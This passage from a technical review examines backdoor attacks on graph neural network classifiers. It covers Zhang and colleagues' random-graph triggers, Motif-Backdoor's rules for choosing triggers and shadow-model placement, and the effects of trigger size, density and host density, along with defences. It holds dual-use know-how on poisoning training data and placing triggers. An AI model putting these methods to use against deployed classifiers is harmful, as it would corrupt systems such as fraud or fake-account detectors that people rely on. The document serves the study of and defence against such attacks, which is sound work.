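Zhang and colleagues suspect that ER did best because the other two models produce subgraphs more like those in clean graphs, which would make it harder to train a GNN to associate the trigger with the target label. Real networks often have small-world structure and power-law degrees, meaning that a few nodes have very many edges and most have few. The explanation is plausible, and according to Yang and colleagues, later work that counted small motifs also found that triggers unlike normal subgraphs are more effective. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how similar any trigger was to the clean data, and their settings make the explanation doubtful for the small-world model in particular.

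Unlike a random graph, a small-world graph keeps many of the triangles of the original ring, while a few rewired edges provide shortcuts across it. According to Runestone Academy's *WS Graphs*, a rewiring probability of 0 leaves a regular ring, a probability of 1 makes the graph completely random, and the interesting behaviour lies in between. At a probability of 0.8, a triangle from the ring keeps all three of its edges with a probability of only 0.2³ = 0.008. A ring of 13 nodes with four neighbours each has 13 triangles, so on average about 0.1 of them survive. Nearly all the triangles in the rewired graph therefore arise by chance. A purely random graph with the same 26 edges would have about ten.

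A small difference from ER remains, which users of igraph, another graph library, discussed in the forum thread *Minimum degree in a sample_smallworld() graph*. The original model keeps one end of each edge in place, whereas igraph's function moves both ends. In the original model, each node therefore has at least k/2 edges, or two in the example, even if the model rewires every edge. This makes degrees somewhat more even than in an ER graph, where a node can have no edges. It does little to make the graph resemble a social network, where degrees are usually very uneven.

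Preferential attachment produces a graph that differs from an ER graph in that the four starting nodes never have edges among themselves and every later node has at least four edges. It is less clear whether the result resembles part of a Twitter graph. An average Twitter graph has 63 nodes with about 32 edges each, so even a user who follows everyone has only about twice the average degree, far less than the extreme hubs of a power law. The 13 host nodes are also a random sample, which will often miss the hubs in a network that has only a few.

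Density can serve as a rough measure of how closely a trigger resembles ordinary subgraphs in the data. Thirteen random nodes in an average Twitter graph have about 41 edges among them, compared with 36 in the preferential-attachment trigger, about 31 in the ER trigger and 26 in the small-world trigger. The small-world trigger is the least natural by this measure, so under Zhang and colleagues' explanation it should have been the most effective, but the ER trigger did better. On COLLAB, 15 random nodes have about 54 edges, compared with 42 for ER, 44 for preferential attachment and 45 for the small-world model. This order fits the explanation, but the differences between the triggers are smaller than the ordinary variation between ER draws. A better test would keep the number of edges fixed and gradually raise the rewiring probability from 0 to 1. If resemblance to a small world weakens a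 trigger, attack success should be lowest at intermediate probabilities, where the small-world structure is strongest.

By the figures above, inserting any of these triggers removes more edges than it adds. At a density of 0.4, an average host loses about 10 edges with an ER trigger, 15 with a small-world trigger and 5 with a preferential-attachment trigger. At the default density of 0.8, by contrast, a Twitter host gains about 22 edges. The ranking of these triggers, which make part of the graph sparser, may therefore not hold for the dense triggers in the main experiments.

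Random generation does not guarantee that a trigger is unique. A trigger with 13 nodes and 31 edges can be assigned to the nodes of a 63-node host in about 6.5 × 10²² ways. If each pair of host nodes had an edge independently with probability 0.523, each assignment would have about a 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴ chance of matching the trigger on all 78 node pairs. The expected number of accidental copies would then be about 0.1 per graph, or more than 2,000 in a 130-node host with the same density. These figures are rough because edges in real networks are not independent, but in large hosts even a complicated 13-node pattern can occur without an attacker.

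### One trigger or a new one each time

In a separate experiment on Twitter, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the trigger has to be the same in every graph. In one condition, they drew a single ER subgraph and reused it in all poisoned training graphs and all test graphs. In the other, they drew a new subgraph of the same size and expected density for each graph. Both conditions used the default density of 0.8.

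| Trigger, tested on Twitter | Backdoor accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The 0.01 gap in success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.07, so either condition could still have a modest advantage. The experiment does show that the attack does not need one exact trigger shape. In the random condition, the model saw about 49 different triggers in training and responded to new ones in the test graphs, with a success rate of 0.81. The backdoored model reached only 0.28 without triggers in the earlier comparison.

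Zhang and colleagues suspect that the random triggers are structurally similar and may even be isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the numbering of their nodes. The second suggestion is easy to check. Two independent ER draws agree on any one pair of nodes with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For one particular matching of their nodes, they agree on all 78 pairs with probability 0.68⁷⁸. There are 13! matchings, so the probability that any of them works is at most

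$$13! \times 0.68^{78} \approx 0.0005$$

Fewer than one in a thousand pairs of triggers would be isomorphic, so nearly all of the 49 triggers have different shapes. They must share a looser property, such as having about 62 edges among 13 nodes or raising the degrees of those nodes by about three.

This doesn't show that the model trained on the fixed trigger relied on the same cue. That model saw one shape 49 times and could have learned some of its details, whereas the model trained on random triggers had no repeated details to learn. If the fixed-trigger model were tested with newly drawn triggers and its success rate stayed near 0.82, it would also be responding to something general. Zhang and colleagues changed the training and test triggers together, so their two success rates can't be used to tell whether it did.

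### What a GNN can tell apart

A GNN of the kind described at the start cannot recognise every shape, because it cannot separate two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test fails to separate. For example, suppose an ego network has a central user and six contacts, whose only edges are to the user and to each other. In one version the contacts form a ring of six, and in the other they form two separate triangles. Each contact has degree 3 and the central user has degree 6 in both versions. With the simplified GIN layer used earlier, which adds up degrees, every contact gets 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 15 and the central user gets 6 + 6 × 3 = 24. The readout is 6 × 15 + 24 = 114 for both graphs. Further layers and trained weights do not help, because at every step each contact receives the same inputs in both versions.

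Both patterns have a density of 0.4, but one has two triangles among the contacts and the other has none. A GIN with degree as its only feature would have to treat them as the same trigger. Such a model therefore cannot reliably count triangles, though it can respond to them indirectly when they occur with higher degrees.

In real hosts the limit is usually less strict. The contacts would have different edges to the rest of the graph, which would give them different vectors after a layer or two. The test, and in principle GIN, could then often separate the two versions. However, these outside edges also make the shape harder to learn. On Twitter, most of a trigger node's edges lead outside the trigger and change from host to host. To recognise the exact trigger, the model would have to find 13 nodes among 63 and separate their 78 connections from the surrounding edges, after training on only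 49 examples. A cue that survives the mixing, such as an unusual number of edges among nodes that would otherwise have few between them, seems much easier to learn.

Models can nevertheless learn more about a trigger than its average density. The three attached triggers in the *BadImplant* experiments were ER draws with the same size and density setting. On the Reddit data, the GCN still nearly always returned the label that belonged to the trigger in the graph, which it could not have done by responding only to the shared density setting.

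Telling the triggers apart still does not require the GCN to recognise an exact shape. On Reddit-Multi-5k each trigger has 51 nodes and a density setting of 0.2, which gives 255 edges on average with a standard deviation of about 14. The edge counts of two draws will typically differ by about 16, and their lists of degrees will differ too. When a trigger is attached, its nodes have the same degrees in every host, except for the node that carries the connecting edge. The GCN could distinguish the three triggers by those degrees without learning which nodes are neighbours. That would fit the weaker results with replacement, where the degrees of the trigger nodes also depend on the host.

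One could distinguish between these explanations by altering the trigger after training. Replacing two edges a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b keeps every node's degree but changes which nodes are connected. If the attack still succeeded after many such swaps, the model would be relying on degrees, whereas a failure would mean that the arrangement of the edges matters. Neither study reports this test.

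### The Bitcoin trigger

On Bitcoin the trigger can hardly be an exact pattern that clean graphs lack. With t = 3 and the default ρ of 0.8, an ER draw gives

- a triangle with probability 0.8³ = 0.512,
- a two-edge path with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384,
- a single edge with probability 0.096, and
- no edges with probability 0.008, in which case Zhang and colleagues draw again.

In a Bitcoin ego network, the central node has an edge to every other node. A 12-node graph of average density has about 23 edges. Eleven of them belong to the central node, and each of the other 12 forms a triangle with it, so the graph has at least 12 triangles before the attacker modifies it. It also has at least 43 two-edge paths, one for each pair of outer nodes without an edge between them. A model therefore can't detect a trigger by checking whether the graph contains either pattern.

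The backdoored model responded more strongly to the inserted trigger than the clean model did, although on Bitcoin the difference barely exceeded sampling error. If the difference is real, the backdoored model probably learned to react to a small change in edges or degrees.

The size of that change depends on which shape the draw produced, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. A triangle adds about two edges to an average host and never deletes any, while a two-edge path adds a net of about one. In roughly one insertion in twenty, the three chosen nodes already form a triangle, so inserting a triangular trigger leaves the graph unchanged. The model also has few poisoned examples to learn from. At a 5% poisoning rate, the training set contains about 22 altered graphs, and only about 11 of these were illicit transactions before the attacker relabelled them.

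## Small motifs as triggers

A trigger of three or four nodes can take only a few shapes, so an attacker can count how often each shape occurs in the data before choosing one. In *Motif-Backdoor*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) did this and concluded that shapes rare or missing in the data usually make better triggers. Zhang and colleagues had suspected something similar about their ER triggers but did not measure how closely they resembled clean graphs.

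### The eight patterns

Zheng and colleagues define a motif as a subgraph that occurs significantly more often in a type of network than random subgraphs do. But they use the word for all eight connected patterns of three or four nodes. The triggers they prefer never occur in the dataset, so they are not motifs of that dataset by this definition. "Graphlet", the term in *GRAFT* for any small connected induced subgraph, would fit better.

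Each name starts with the number of nodes, and the patterns are ordered from fewer edges to more. The last column shows the average number of copies of each pattern per target-class graph in DBLP_v1, a set of graphs built from computer science publications.

| Motif | Shape | Edges | Density | Copies per target-class graph, DBLP_v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M31 | Path of three nodes | 2 | 0.67 | 49.84 |
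| M32 | Triangle | 3 | 1.00 | 19.68 |
| M41, M42 | Path and star of four nodes | 3 | 0.50 | 33.03, 185.08 |
| M43 | Ring of four | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| M44 | Triangle with a tail | 4 | 0.67 | 16.74 |
| M45 | Ring of four with one diagonal | 5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| M46 | Four nodes with every edge | 6 | 1.00 | 19.36 |

The counts come from a program called Orca, which counts only induced copies, where the nodes have exactly the pattern's edges. Four nodes with all six edges therefore count only as M46, although they contain six copies of M45 and three of M43 if extra edges are ignored. Ignoring extra edges, an average target-class graph in DBLP_v1 has at least 116 copies of M45 and 58 of M43, the two patterns for which Orca's count is zero.

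Zheng and colleagues use motifs of at most four nodes because larger motifs take more time to find and more space to store, and because larger triggers would reduce clean accuracy more. They also note that motif search is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows, but this difficulty arises when the pattern size can grow. A computer can easily check all 27,405 sets of four atoms in a 30-atom molecule, or all 142,506 sets of five, and *GRAFT* considers patterns of up to five nodes.

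### From counts to a poisoned graph

The attacker runs Orca on the available graphs and averages the counts separately for graphs with the target label and for the rest. Three rules then select the trigger, in order of priority:

1. Prefer a motif that does not occur in the data.
2. Prefer a motif that is more common in target-class graphs than in others.
3. Prefer a motif with more edges.

Zheng and colleagues found no copies of M32, M43, M44, M45 or M46 in NCI1, a set of 4,110 small molecules. All five tie at zero under the second rule, so the third rule selects M46.

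A small sample is usually enough to estimate these counts. With 5% of DBLP_v1, every count in the table stayed within 12% of its value for the full dataset. On NCI1, however, the difference in motif counts between the two classes fell from 17.64 to 11.32. A small sample can also miss a rare motif entirely. In 5% of NCI1, about 205 graphs, a pattern that occurs in 1.5% of molecules has about a 5% chance of not appearing. If the rarity claim is right, this should do little harm to the attack, because a pattern that rare should work almost as well as an absent one.

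To choose the host nodes, the attacker trains a shadow model, a substitute that imitates the model under attack. The attacker submits the available graphs to the target model, records its confidence in each class, and trains a two-layer GCN to reproduce those confidences. Within each host graph, the attacker then ranks nodes by degree centrality, which is a node's degree divided by N − 1 in a graph of N nodes, and keeps the top k as candidates. The division does not affect the ranking within a graph. Each candidate r receives the score

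$$s_r = |F(G \setminus r) - F(G)|$$

where F is the shadow model's output and G∖r is the graph without node r. If removing an atom raises the shadow model's confidence in the target label from 0.20 to 0.35, its score is 0.15. An atom whose removal lowers the confidence by 0.15 gets the same score, so the rule finds influential nodes without asking which way they influence the label. The highest-scoring candidates become the trigger's nodes, and the attacker relabels the graph as usual.

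The choice of k made little difference to the attack success rate, which stayed between 97.72% and 98.55% over five values of k for a GCN on NCI1.

An attacker can count motifs without access to the model but needs access to decide where to place the trigger. This step requires querying a trained target model many times, and the victim must then continue training that model on the poisoned data. An attacker who only contributes graphs before training begins has no trained model to query. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the extensive queries increase the risk of detection.

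### Motif frequency and attack success

Zheng and colleagues tested each of the eight motifs as a trigger at random host nodes, using GCN, SAGPool and GIN on four datasets: NCI1, DBLP_v1 (19,456 graphs), PROTEINS (1,113 proteins) and AIDS (2,000 small molecules). Most results for these 96 combinations appear only in charts. The text gives success rates for three motifs used as the trigger in both training and testing, all with a GCN: 67.46% for M41 on DBLP_v1, 84.13% for M32 on AIDS and 63.33% for M44 on PROTEINS.

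The clearest evidence that rarer motifs make better triggers comes from NCI1, where each of the five motifs missing from the dataset had a higher ASR than any of the three that occur in it. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on other datasets and concluded that a missing or infrequent motif is "often more effective" than one that is present.

DBLP_v1 is a large exception. M41 had the highest ASR of the eight motifs on the GCN, although an average target-class graph already contains 33 copies of it and five of the other motifs are rarer there. Zheng and colleagues also mention that M41 and M42 can both outperform M46 on this dataset, and M42 is the most common four-node pattern in the table. They attribute M41's result to its distribution between the classes, since graphs with the other label average only 9.34 copies. Their second rule comes from this explanation.

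The order of the rules then creates a problem. M43 and M45 do not occur in the target class, and if they are also missing from the other class, the rules rank M45 above M41. In the later comparison of attacks, the version that selected its motif by the rules and placed it at random reached only 31.62% for the GCN on DBLP_v1, compared with 67.46% for M41 with random placement. The full attack, which adds the placement step, reached 64.57%. Its 2.9-point gap from M41 is about the size of the sampling error, but the 36-point gap between the two randomly placed triggers is far larger. Unless the two experiments had different settings, M41 was a much better trigger than the one selected by the rules.

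### Is rarity the cause?

A rare pattern might work better as a trigger because its presence is a stronger sign of the target label. NCI1 has about 3,080 training graphs, and at a 10% poisoning rate about 308 of them carry the trigger and the target label. If no clean graph contains the trigger's pattern, every training graph that contains it has the target label. But nearly all molecules contain a path of three atoms. If every clean graph contains the trigger's pattern in the same way, and the two classes are equally common among the remaining 2,770 graphs, only 55% of the training graphs with the pattern have the target label, and its mere presence is almost useless for predicting the label.

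Under the same assumptions, a pattern's rarity among graphs with other labels matters, rather than its rarity in the whole dataset. If a pattern occurs in 80% of clean target-class graphs and 20% of the others, 84% of the graphs containing it have the target label, even though half of all clean graphs contain it. A pattern that occurs in 10% of the other graphs and in no clean target-class graph is much rarer, but only 69% of the graphs containing it have the target label. This account fits both the missing motifs on NCI1 and M41 on DBLP_v1. It is only a rough guide, because a GNN responds to sums over neighbours and cannot directly check whether a pattern is present.

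Inserting a motif that is common in the target class, such as M41, could change some labels even without a backdoor, because a clean model may have learned that the motif is typical of that class. One inserted copy is small compared with the gap of 24 copies between the classes, but its three edges can form further copies with edges already in the graph. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often a clean model gives the target label to graphs with an inserted motif, so part of the 67.46% could come from the insertion alone.

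Edge count is a second possible explanation, and on NCI1 it is almost impossible to separate from rarity. The three motifs that occur there contain no ring, while the five missing ones all contain a ring of three or four atoms. A ring takes more edges than a tree on the same nodes. Four random atoms in an average NCI1 molecule have about 0.45 bonds among them, so replacing their connections with a trigger gives the following net gains in edges.

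| Motif | Occurs in NCI1 | Expected net gain in edges |
|---|---|---|
| M31 | Yes | 1.8 |
| M41, M42 | Yes | 2.6 |
| M32 | No | 2.8 |
| M43, M44 | No | 3.6 |
| M45 | No | 4.6 |
| M46 | No | 5.6 |

Every missing motif adds more edges than any motif that occurs, so a model that reacted only to extra edges could produce the same split in success rates. The most useful comparison is between M32 and the pair M41 and M42, because all three have three edges and add nearly the same number to the host. M32 did better, which favours rarity over edge count as the explanation. But its edges connect three nodes instead of four, so density could also be the cause. Without the exact rates, it is also unclear whether the difference exceeds sampling error.

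A cleaner test would compare motifs with the same number of nodes and edges. M43 and M44 both have four of each, so a dataset in which one is common and the other rare would separate rarity from size and density. M41 and M42 also have the same number of nodes and edges as each other. On DBLP_v1 with a GCN, M41 did better than the more common M42. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but M41's concentration in the target class could equally explain it.

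Tests that used one trigger in training and another at test time also suggest that the exact pattern matters less than the rarity claim implies. A GCN trained on AIDS with M32, a triangle, gave an ASR of 84.13% when the test graphs contained M32 and 84.63% when they contained M43, a ring of four. The only three-node pattern these motifs share is the path, but every node in both has two neighbours within the trigger. On PROTEINS, a GCN trained with M44 reached 63.33% for M44 and 71.75% for M46. This shows that a model can respond to a motif that was never its training trigger, but the difference is within sampling error for about 133 non-target test graphs, so it does not establish that the denser motif works better.

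Zheng and colleagues attribute the PROTEINS result to the fact that M46 contains all the other patterns. A model that had learned to detect extra edges or higher degrees would produce the same result. Such a model would also explain why the ASR fell by an average of only 4.17% when Zheng and colleagues deleted the 10% of edges in each test graph whose end nodes shared the smallest proportion of neighbours.

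Later work has adopted the rarity rule without settling these questions. *GRAFT*, which attacks classifiers of circuit designs, also puts missing patterns first but then prefers fewer edges, the reverse of Zheng and colleagues' third rule, because a sparse pattern is easier to add to a circuit and harder to notice. *GRAFT* does not test the patterns against each other, and its triggers cover at least 10% of a circuit's nodes, or about 67 nodes in the smallest of the three base circuits for detecting malicious hardware. Its success rates of 98% to 100% on test sets of five to eight circuits are therefore weak evidence of how well a single rare pattern works.

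Chen, Mu and Zheng (2026), in *Motif-augmented Contrastive Learning-based Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, based a defence on the rarity finding. Their method adds rare or missing motifs to training graphs and trains a second model on the altered graphs. Disagreements between this model and the suspect model help identify poisoned examples. The complete defence reduced Motif-Backdoor's average ASR to 12.91%, compared with 20.94% when random deletions of nodes and edges replaced the added motifs. The improvement fits the hypothesis but does not isolate the effect of rarity, because added motifs and random deletions alter the graphs in different ways.

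### The gain over other attacks

Zheng and colleagues report that Motif-Backdoor improves ASR by an average of 14.73% over five other attacks, by which they mean percentage points. Averaging their results over three models and four datasets gives 84.65% for Motif-Backdoor and 69.59% for the other attacks, a difference of 15.06 points, or 22% in relative terms. This differs from the reported 14.73 almost entirely because they state Motif-Backdoor's average as 84.31% in their text.

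The five attacks are an ER trigger at random nodes, GTA, MIA, MaxDCC and Motif-R. GTA uses the tailored triggers of *Graph Backdoor*. MIA chooses the host nodes with an explainer, while MaxDCC uses a structural score. Motif-R is Motif-Backdoor with random placement. The table gives the averages as percentages, alongside those from Chen and colleagues, who repeated the comparison on GIN only. Their paper shares two authors with the original work.

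| Attack | All three models, 2022 | GIN, 2022 | GIN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 56.3 | 67.7 | 78.4 |
| MIA | 64.3 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| MaxDCC | 74.2 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| GTA | 76.4 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Motif-R | 76.8 | 84.4 | not tested |
| Motif-Backdoor | 84.6 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

The average gain depends heavily on the weakest competitors. Motif-Backdoor is 28 points ahead of ER but only about 8 ahead of GTA and Motif-R. It has the highest ASR in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, which would be unlikely if it had no advantage. But its lead over the best competitor exceeds sampling error in only three combinations, all with a GCN. The lead is 15 points on PROTEINS, 27 on DBLP_v1 and 4 on AIDS, where it only narrowly exceeds sampling error.

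Motif-R differs from the full attack only in placement, so the gap between them measures what the placement step adds. The gap averages 14.0 points for GCN, 6.0 for GIN and 3.7 for SAGPool. It may be larger for GCN because the shadow model is also a GCN and its scores transfer less well to other architectures, although most of the GCN gain comes from two datasets.

The trigger budgets were only partly equal. Zheng and colleagues limited every attack to four nodes. Their formal definition also includes a maximum number of edges, but the settings give no value for it. A four-node ER trigger at their density of 0.8 has 4.8 edges on average, whereas M46 has six. The attacks also require different amounts of knowledge about the model. The two smallest drops in clean accuracy were similar, at 2.65 points for Motif-Backdoor and 2.75 for MaxDCC.

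Another reason to be cautious about treating the comparison as a test of the rarity claim is that Zheng and colleagues derived their selection rules from attack results on the same four datasets and three models they used to compare the attacks. A dataset not used to derive the rules would have provided a more independent test.

The ER results on NCI1 are especially hard to explain if rarity is the main cause. A random draw of four nodes at density 0.8 produces M43, M44, M45 or M46 with probability 0.90, and none of these occurs in NCI1. Most such ER triggers are therefore as rare as any trigger the rules could select. Yet ER reached 76.15% on GCN, 55.13% on SAGPool and 76.13% on GIN, while Motif-R, also placed at random nodes, reached 96.12%, 88.01% and 97.71%. Edge count or an ER trigger with fewer than four nodes could explain some of the difference.

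Motif-Backdoor has since become a benchmark for defences, and *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) tests it alongside ER and GTA. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same poisoning rate and size limit but used ten-fold cross-validation, and Motif-Backdoor's lead over the four attacks in both comparisons shrank from 12.2 points to 7.7. GTA was ahead on PROTEINS and AIDS, but by margins too small to matter. The ER attack changed most, rising from 39.76% to 62.29% on DBLP_v1 and from 76.13% to 98.33% on NCI1, where Motif-Backdoor reached 100%.

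## Trigger size and trigger density

Zheng and colleagues used motifs of at most four nodes. Zhang and colleagues tested random triggers covering up to half of an average host graph and found that larger and denser triggers succeed more often. The attacker's gain seems to depend on how much the trigger stands out from the host's own edges, but a trigger that stands out may also be easier for a defender to notice.

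### Nodes, shares and pairs

Neither the number of trigger nodes t nor their share φ of an average graph measures how much of the host's structure the attacker controls. Insertion rewrites pairs of nodes, and in a host with N nodes the trigger covers this share of the pairs:

$$\frac{t(t-1)}{N(N-1)} \approx \varphi^2$$

A trigger on 20% of the nodes therefore covers only about 4% of the node pairs. In the table, t is rounded up, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, and the last column is calculated for a host graph of average size.

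| φ | Bitcoin: nodes, pairs | Twitter: nodes, pairs | COLLAB: nodes, pairs | Share of the host's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | not tested | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 0.2–0.3% |
| 10% | not tested | 7, 21 | 8, 28 | 1% |
| 20% | 3, 3 | 13, 78 | 15, 105 | 4–5% |
| 30% | 4, 6 | 19, 171 | 23, 253 | 9–10% |
| 40% | 5, 10 | 26, 325 | 30, 435 | 16–17% |
| 50% | 6, 15 | 32, 496 | 37, 666 | 25% |

Doubling φ roughly quadruples the number of node pairs in the trigger, so plotting attack success against φ understates how much the largest triggers differ from the default. The same value of φ also produces very different triggers on different datasets.

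Later researchers continued to measure trigger size as a share of nodes for graph classification. Liu and colleagues varied this share from 10% to 50% in their federated benchmark. For node classification, they used triggers of three to nine nodes, presumably because each trigger attaches to one node of a very large graph, so its share of the graph's nodes would mean little.

### The two sweeps

Zhang and colleagues varied trigger size and trigger density separately, using ER triggers and keeping all other settings at their defaults. They tested sizes from 5% to 50% on Twitter and COLLAB, but started at 20% on Bitcoin because its graphs have only about 11 nodes. They varied density from 0.2 to 1.0. The attack success rate rose with both size and density on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues plot these results but give few of the values in the text.

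Twitter is the only dataset with rates reported at two trigger sizes. When φ increased from 20% to 30%, or from 13 nodes to 19, the ASR rose from 0.82 to 0.90. This gain of 0.08 has a 95% margin of about 0.06, so it just exceeds sampling error. Of 245 fake users, the number that the attack failed to pass off as genuine fell from about 44 to about 25. Clean accuracy dropped by 0.03 at both sizes.

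A full curve can be better evidence that trigger size matters than two points from it. If size had no effect, the attack success rate (ASR) would rise at every step across six sizes only once in 720 times. The six-size curves for Twitter and COLLAB would therefore be convincing if they rise at every step, which is unclear from the text. The Bitcoin curve is weaker evidence because it has only four sizes, which would fall in order by chance once in 24 times. Its ASR is also already 0.78 at the smallest size, and its test set is the smallest of the three.

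The density sweep on Bitcoin is also limited because a three-node trigger can only have one, two or three edges, which give densities of 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If Zhang and colleagues generated one trigger for each of the five density settings, at least two of those triggers had the same shape.

The main difficulty on COLLAB is that the edit already had a large effect on a clean model at the default trigger size. A larger or denser trigger changes more edges and may disrupt the clean model further. If so, part of the rise in ASR has nothing to do with the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues measured the clean model's response only at the default settings, so the two effects cannot be separated from the curves alone. The same problem applies to Twitter, where the edit had no clear effect on the clean model at 13 nodes, but a 19-node trigger changes about 83 node pairs instead of 38.

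Small host graphs may also inflate the results for large triggers, because the trigger replaces any host smaller than itself. At φ = 50%, it replaces every Twitter graph with fewer than 32 nodes.

Xu, Xue and Picek also found that success increased with trigger size, over a range of 5% to 20%. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) tested federated graph classification, including a distributed attack in which several malicious clients each plant their own trigger. Doubling the trigger size from 0.15 to 0.30 raised the distributed attack's ASR from 9% to 80%, a much steeper rise than on Twitter. Increasing trigger density from 0.50 to 0.80 raised it from 30.10% to 47.96%. Density had no strong effect in the centralised version.

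### Why success rises, and where it stops

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a GNN more easily associates a larger or denser trigger with the target label. A rough calculation indicates why. Suppose that each pair of host nodes has an edge independently with probability d. The number of edges among t randomly chosen nodes then varies from graph to graph, and the trigger replaces that number with its own. Measured in standard deviations of the host's ordinary variation, the change is

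$$C = \frac{|\rho - d|}{\sqrt{d(1-d)}}\,\sqrt{\frac{t(t-1)}{2}}$$

C measures the contrast between the trigger and the host. It grows with the gap between their densities and almost in proportion to the number of trigger nodes. On Twitter, with ρ = 0.8 and d = 0.523, C is 1.4 for a four-node trigger, 4.9 for 13 nodes and 7.3 for 19. Four random nodes in a clean graph often have as many edges between them as the four-node trigger, but 13 random nodes almost never have as many as the default 13-node trigger. Real networks are more clustered than this model assumes, so the true contrast is probably lower.

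However, the model's input does not mark the trigger nodes, and a GNN mixes each trigger node's signal with the signals of all its neighbours. With four trigger nodes on Twitter, only about 7% of a trigger node's neighbours belong to the trigger. The share is 27% for 13 nodes, 38% for 19 and 60% for 32, so the host graph also dilutes a larger trigger's signal less. Increasing the trigger density ρ has the same effect. With the trigger size t fixed at 13, raising ρ from 0.2 to 1.0 increases the share from 8% to 31%.

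Contrast and dilution lead to different predictions about the density sweep. On Twitter, C is 5.7 at ρ = 0.2, falls to 1.4 at 0.6 and rises to 8.4 at 1.0, because a very sparse trigger also differs from the host. If only contrast mattered, success would dip in the middle of the sweep. Zhang and colleagues report that success rises with density, which fits better with dilution, or with a model that responds more readily to added edges than to missing ones.

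An attacker can add about the same number of edges with a small, dense trigger as with a larger, sparser one. In an average Twitter host, a complete trigger of 13 nodes adds about 37 edges, and so does a trigger of 17 nodes with a density of 0.8. Comparing these two triggers would test whether the model responds mainly to the number of extra edges, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary size and density together.

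Several limits keep the attack success rate from rising indefinitely. At a rate of 0.90, few graphs remain for the attacker to switch. Density cannot exceed 1, and a trigger as large as its host leaves none of the host's original structure. Some hosts are also denser than the trigger. Inserting a trigger with a density of 0.8 into a Twitter graph with a density of 0.9 removes edges, whereas in an average host it adds them, so the model receives the opposite signal. Even a complete trigger changes nothing if the chosen nodes are already all connected to one another.

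Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, found such a ceiling for node classification. They varied the trigger from three to seven nodes on Cora, a network of 2,708 nodes, and attack success levelled off at five. Their method optimises the triggers' features as well as their edges, and the model classifies a single node with the trigger attached to it, so dilution matters much less than in graph classification. The five-node figure should therefore not carry over to random triggers in whole graphs.

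Researchers disagree about whether an attacker should use the highest density. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) assumes in its experimental set-up that a complete subgraph is the most effective trigger. In the *BadImplant* experiments, Khan and colleagues fixed the density for graphs with node features. They found the choice much more complex for graphs whose connections were the only information, and selected the density for those by cross-validation. By the contrast argument, even their setting of 0.2 for Reddit-Multi-5k gives a very dense trigger, because 51 random nodes in those graphs have a density of less than 0.005.

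### Thinning the host graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of host density by deleting random edges from the Twitter graphs, bringing their average density to values between 0.1 and 0.5. They attacked each version with a trigger of density 0.3 at the default size. Attack success generally fell as the hosts became denser, but it had a local minimum at a host density of 0.3, the same as the trigger's. They reasoned that a GNN has more trouble distinguishing the trigger from ordinary subgraphs when the two have the same density.

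The table shows the contrast and the dilution for each version, calculated from the averages.

| Average host density | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host edges among 13 random nodes | 7.8 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 31.2 | 39.0 |
| Net change when the trigger goes in | +15.6 | +7.8 | 0 | −7.8 | −15.6 |
| Contrast C | 5.9 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Share of a trigger node's neighbours inside the trigger | 42% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 13% |

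Contrast explains the dip at 0.3 but not the general decline, since contrast alone should make success higher at 0.5 than at 0.2 or 0.4. The share of neighbours inside the trigger falls at every step, which would produce a steady decline. Together, the two effects produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe, a downward slope with a dip where the densities match.

Deleting edges also removes information about the label, which could also explain the slope. Zhang and colleagues deleted about four fifths of the edges to reach a density of 0.1. A classifier trained on such graphs probably mistakes more fake users for genuine ones even without a trigger, so the high ASR in sparse hosts could come partly from a weaker classifier. Zhang and colleagues do not report this error rate without a trigger at each density, which would show whether it does.

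The dip is harder to attribute to a weaker classifier, since clean accuracy gives no reason to expect one at 0.3 in particular. But a dip of less than about 0.07 could be chance. If the five rates differed only by noise, the middle one would be lower than both its neighbours a third of the time. The number of edges in a 13-node ER graph drawn with ρ = 0.3 also has a standard deviation of about four, so the trigger's actual density may have been 0.25 or 0.35.

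The scale of Zhang and colleagues' chart begins at 0.5, so the ASR stayed above one half even at its minimum, where the average contrast was zero. One reason may be that 0.3 is only the average host density, so the trigger still adds edges to a host with a density of 0.15 and removes them from one with a density of 0.45. Even in a host whose density matches the trigger's, inserting the trigger changes about 33 pairs without altering the expected number of edges, and the model may learn from the resulting arrangement.

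Contrast also bears on clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues consider an idealised backdoored classifier that returns the target label whenever a graph contains the trigger and otherwise agrees with the clean classifier. If R is the error rate on clean data, y the true label, and z(G) = 1 means that graph G contains the trigger, they prove that

$$R(f_{bd}) \le R(f_0) + \Pr[\,z(G)=1,\ y \ne y_t\,]$$

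where f₀ is the clean classifier and f_bd the backdoored one. The second term is the share of clean graphs that contain the trigger by accident and belong to another class. If that share is 1%, the backdoor costs at most one percentage point of accuracy. Since the random-trigger experiment suggests that real models can respond to something looser than an exact shape, z(G) would have to cover every graph with a similar cue. A trigger that matches the host's density has cues that many clean graphs share, so it could weaken the attack and reduce clean accuracy at the same time.

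### Are dense triggers easy to find?

If contrast makes a trigger effective, a defender might look for the same contrast. Zhang and colleagues avoided complete subgraphs for this reason, and they later tested the idea on their default triggers, which have a density setting of 0.8. They used an existing method to search each graph for a dense subgraph of the true trigger size, which a real defender would not know, and then removed the edges of the subgraph it found.

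| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers that the search found | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
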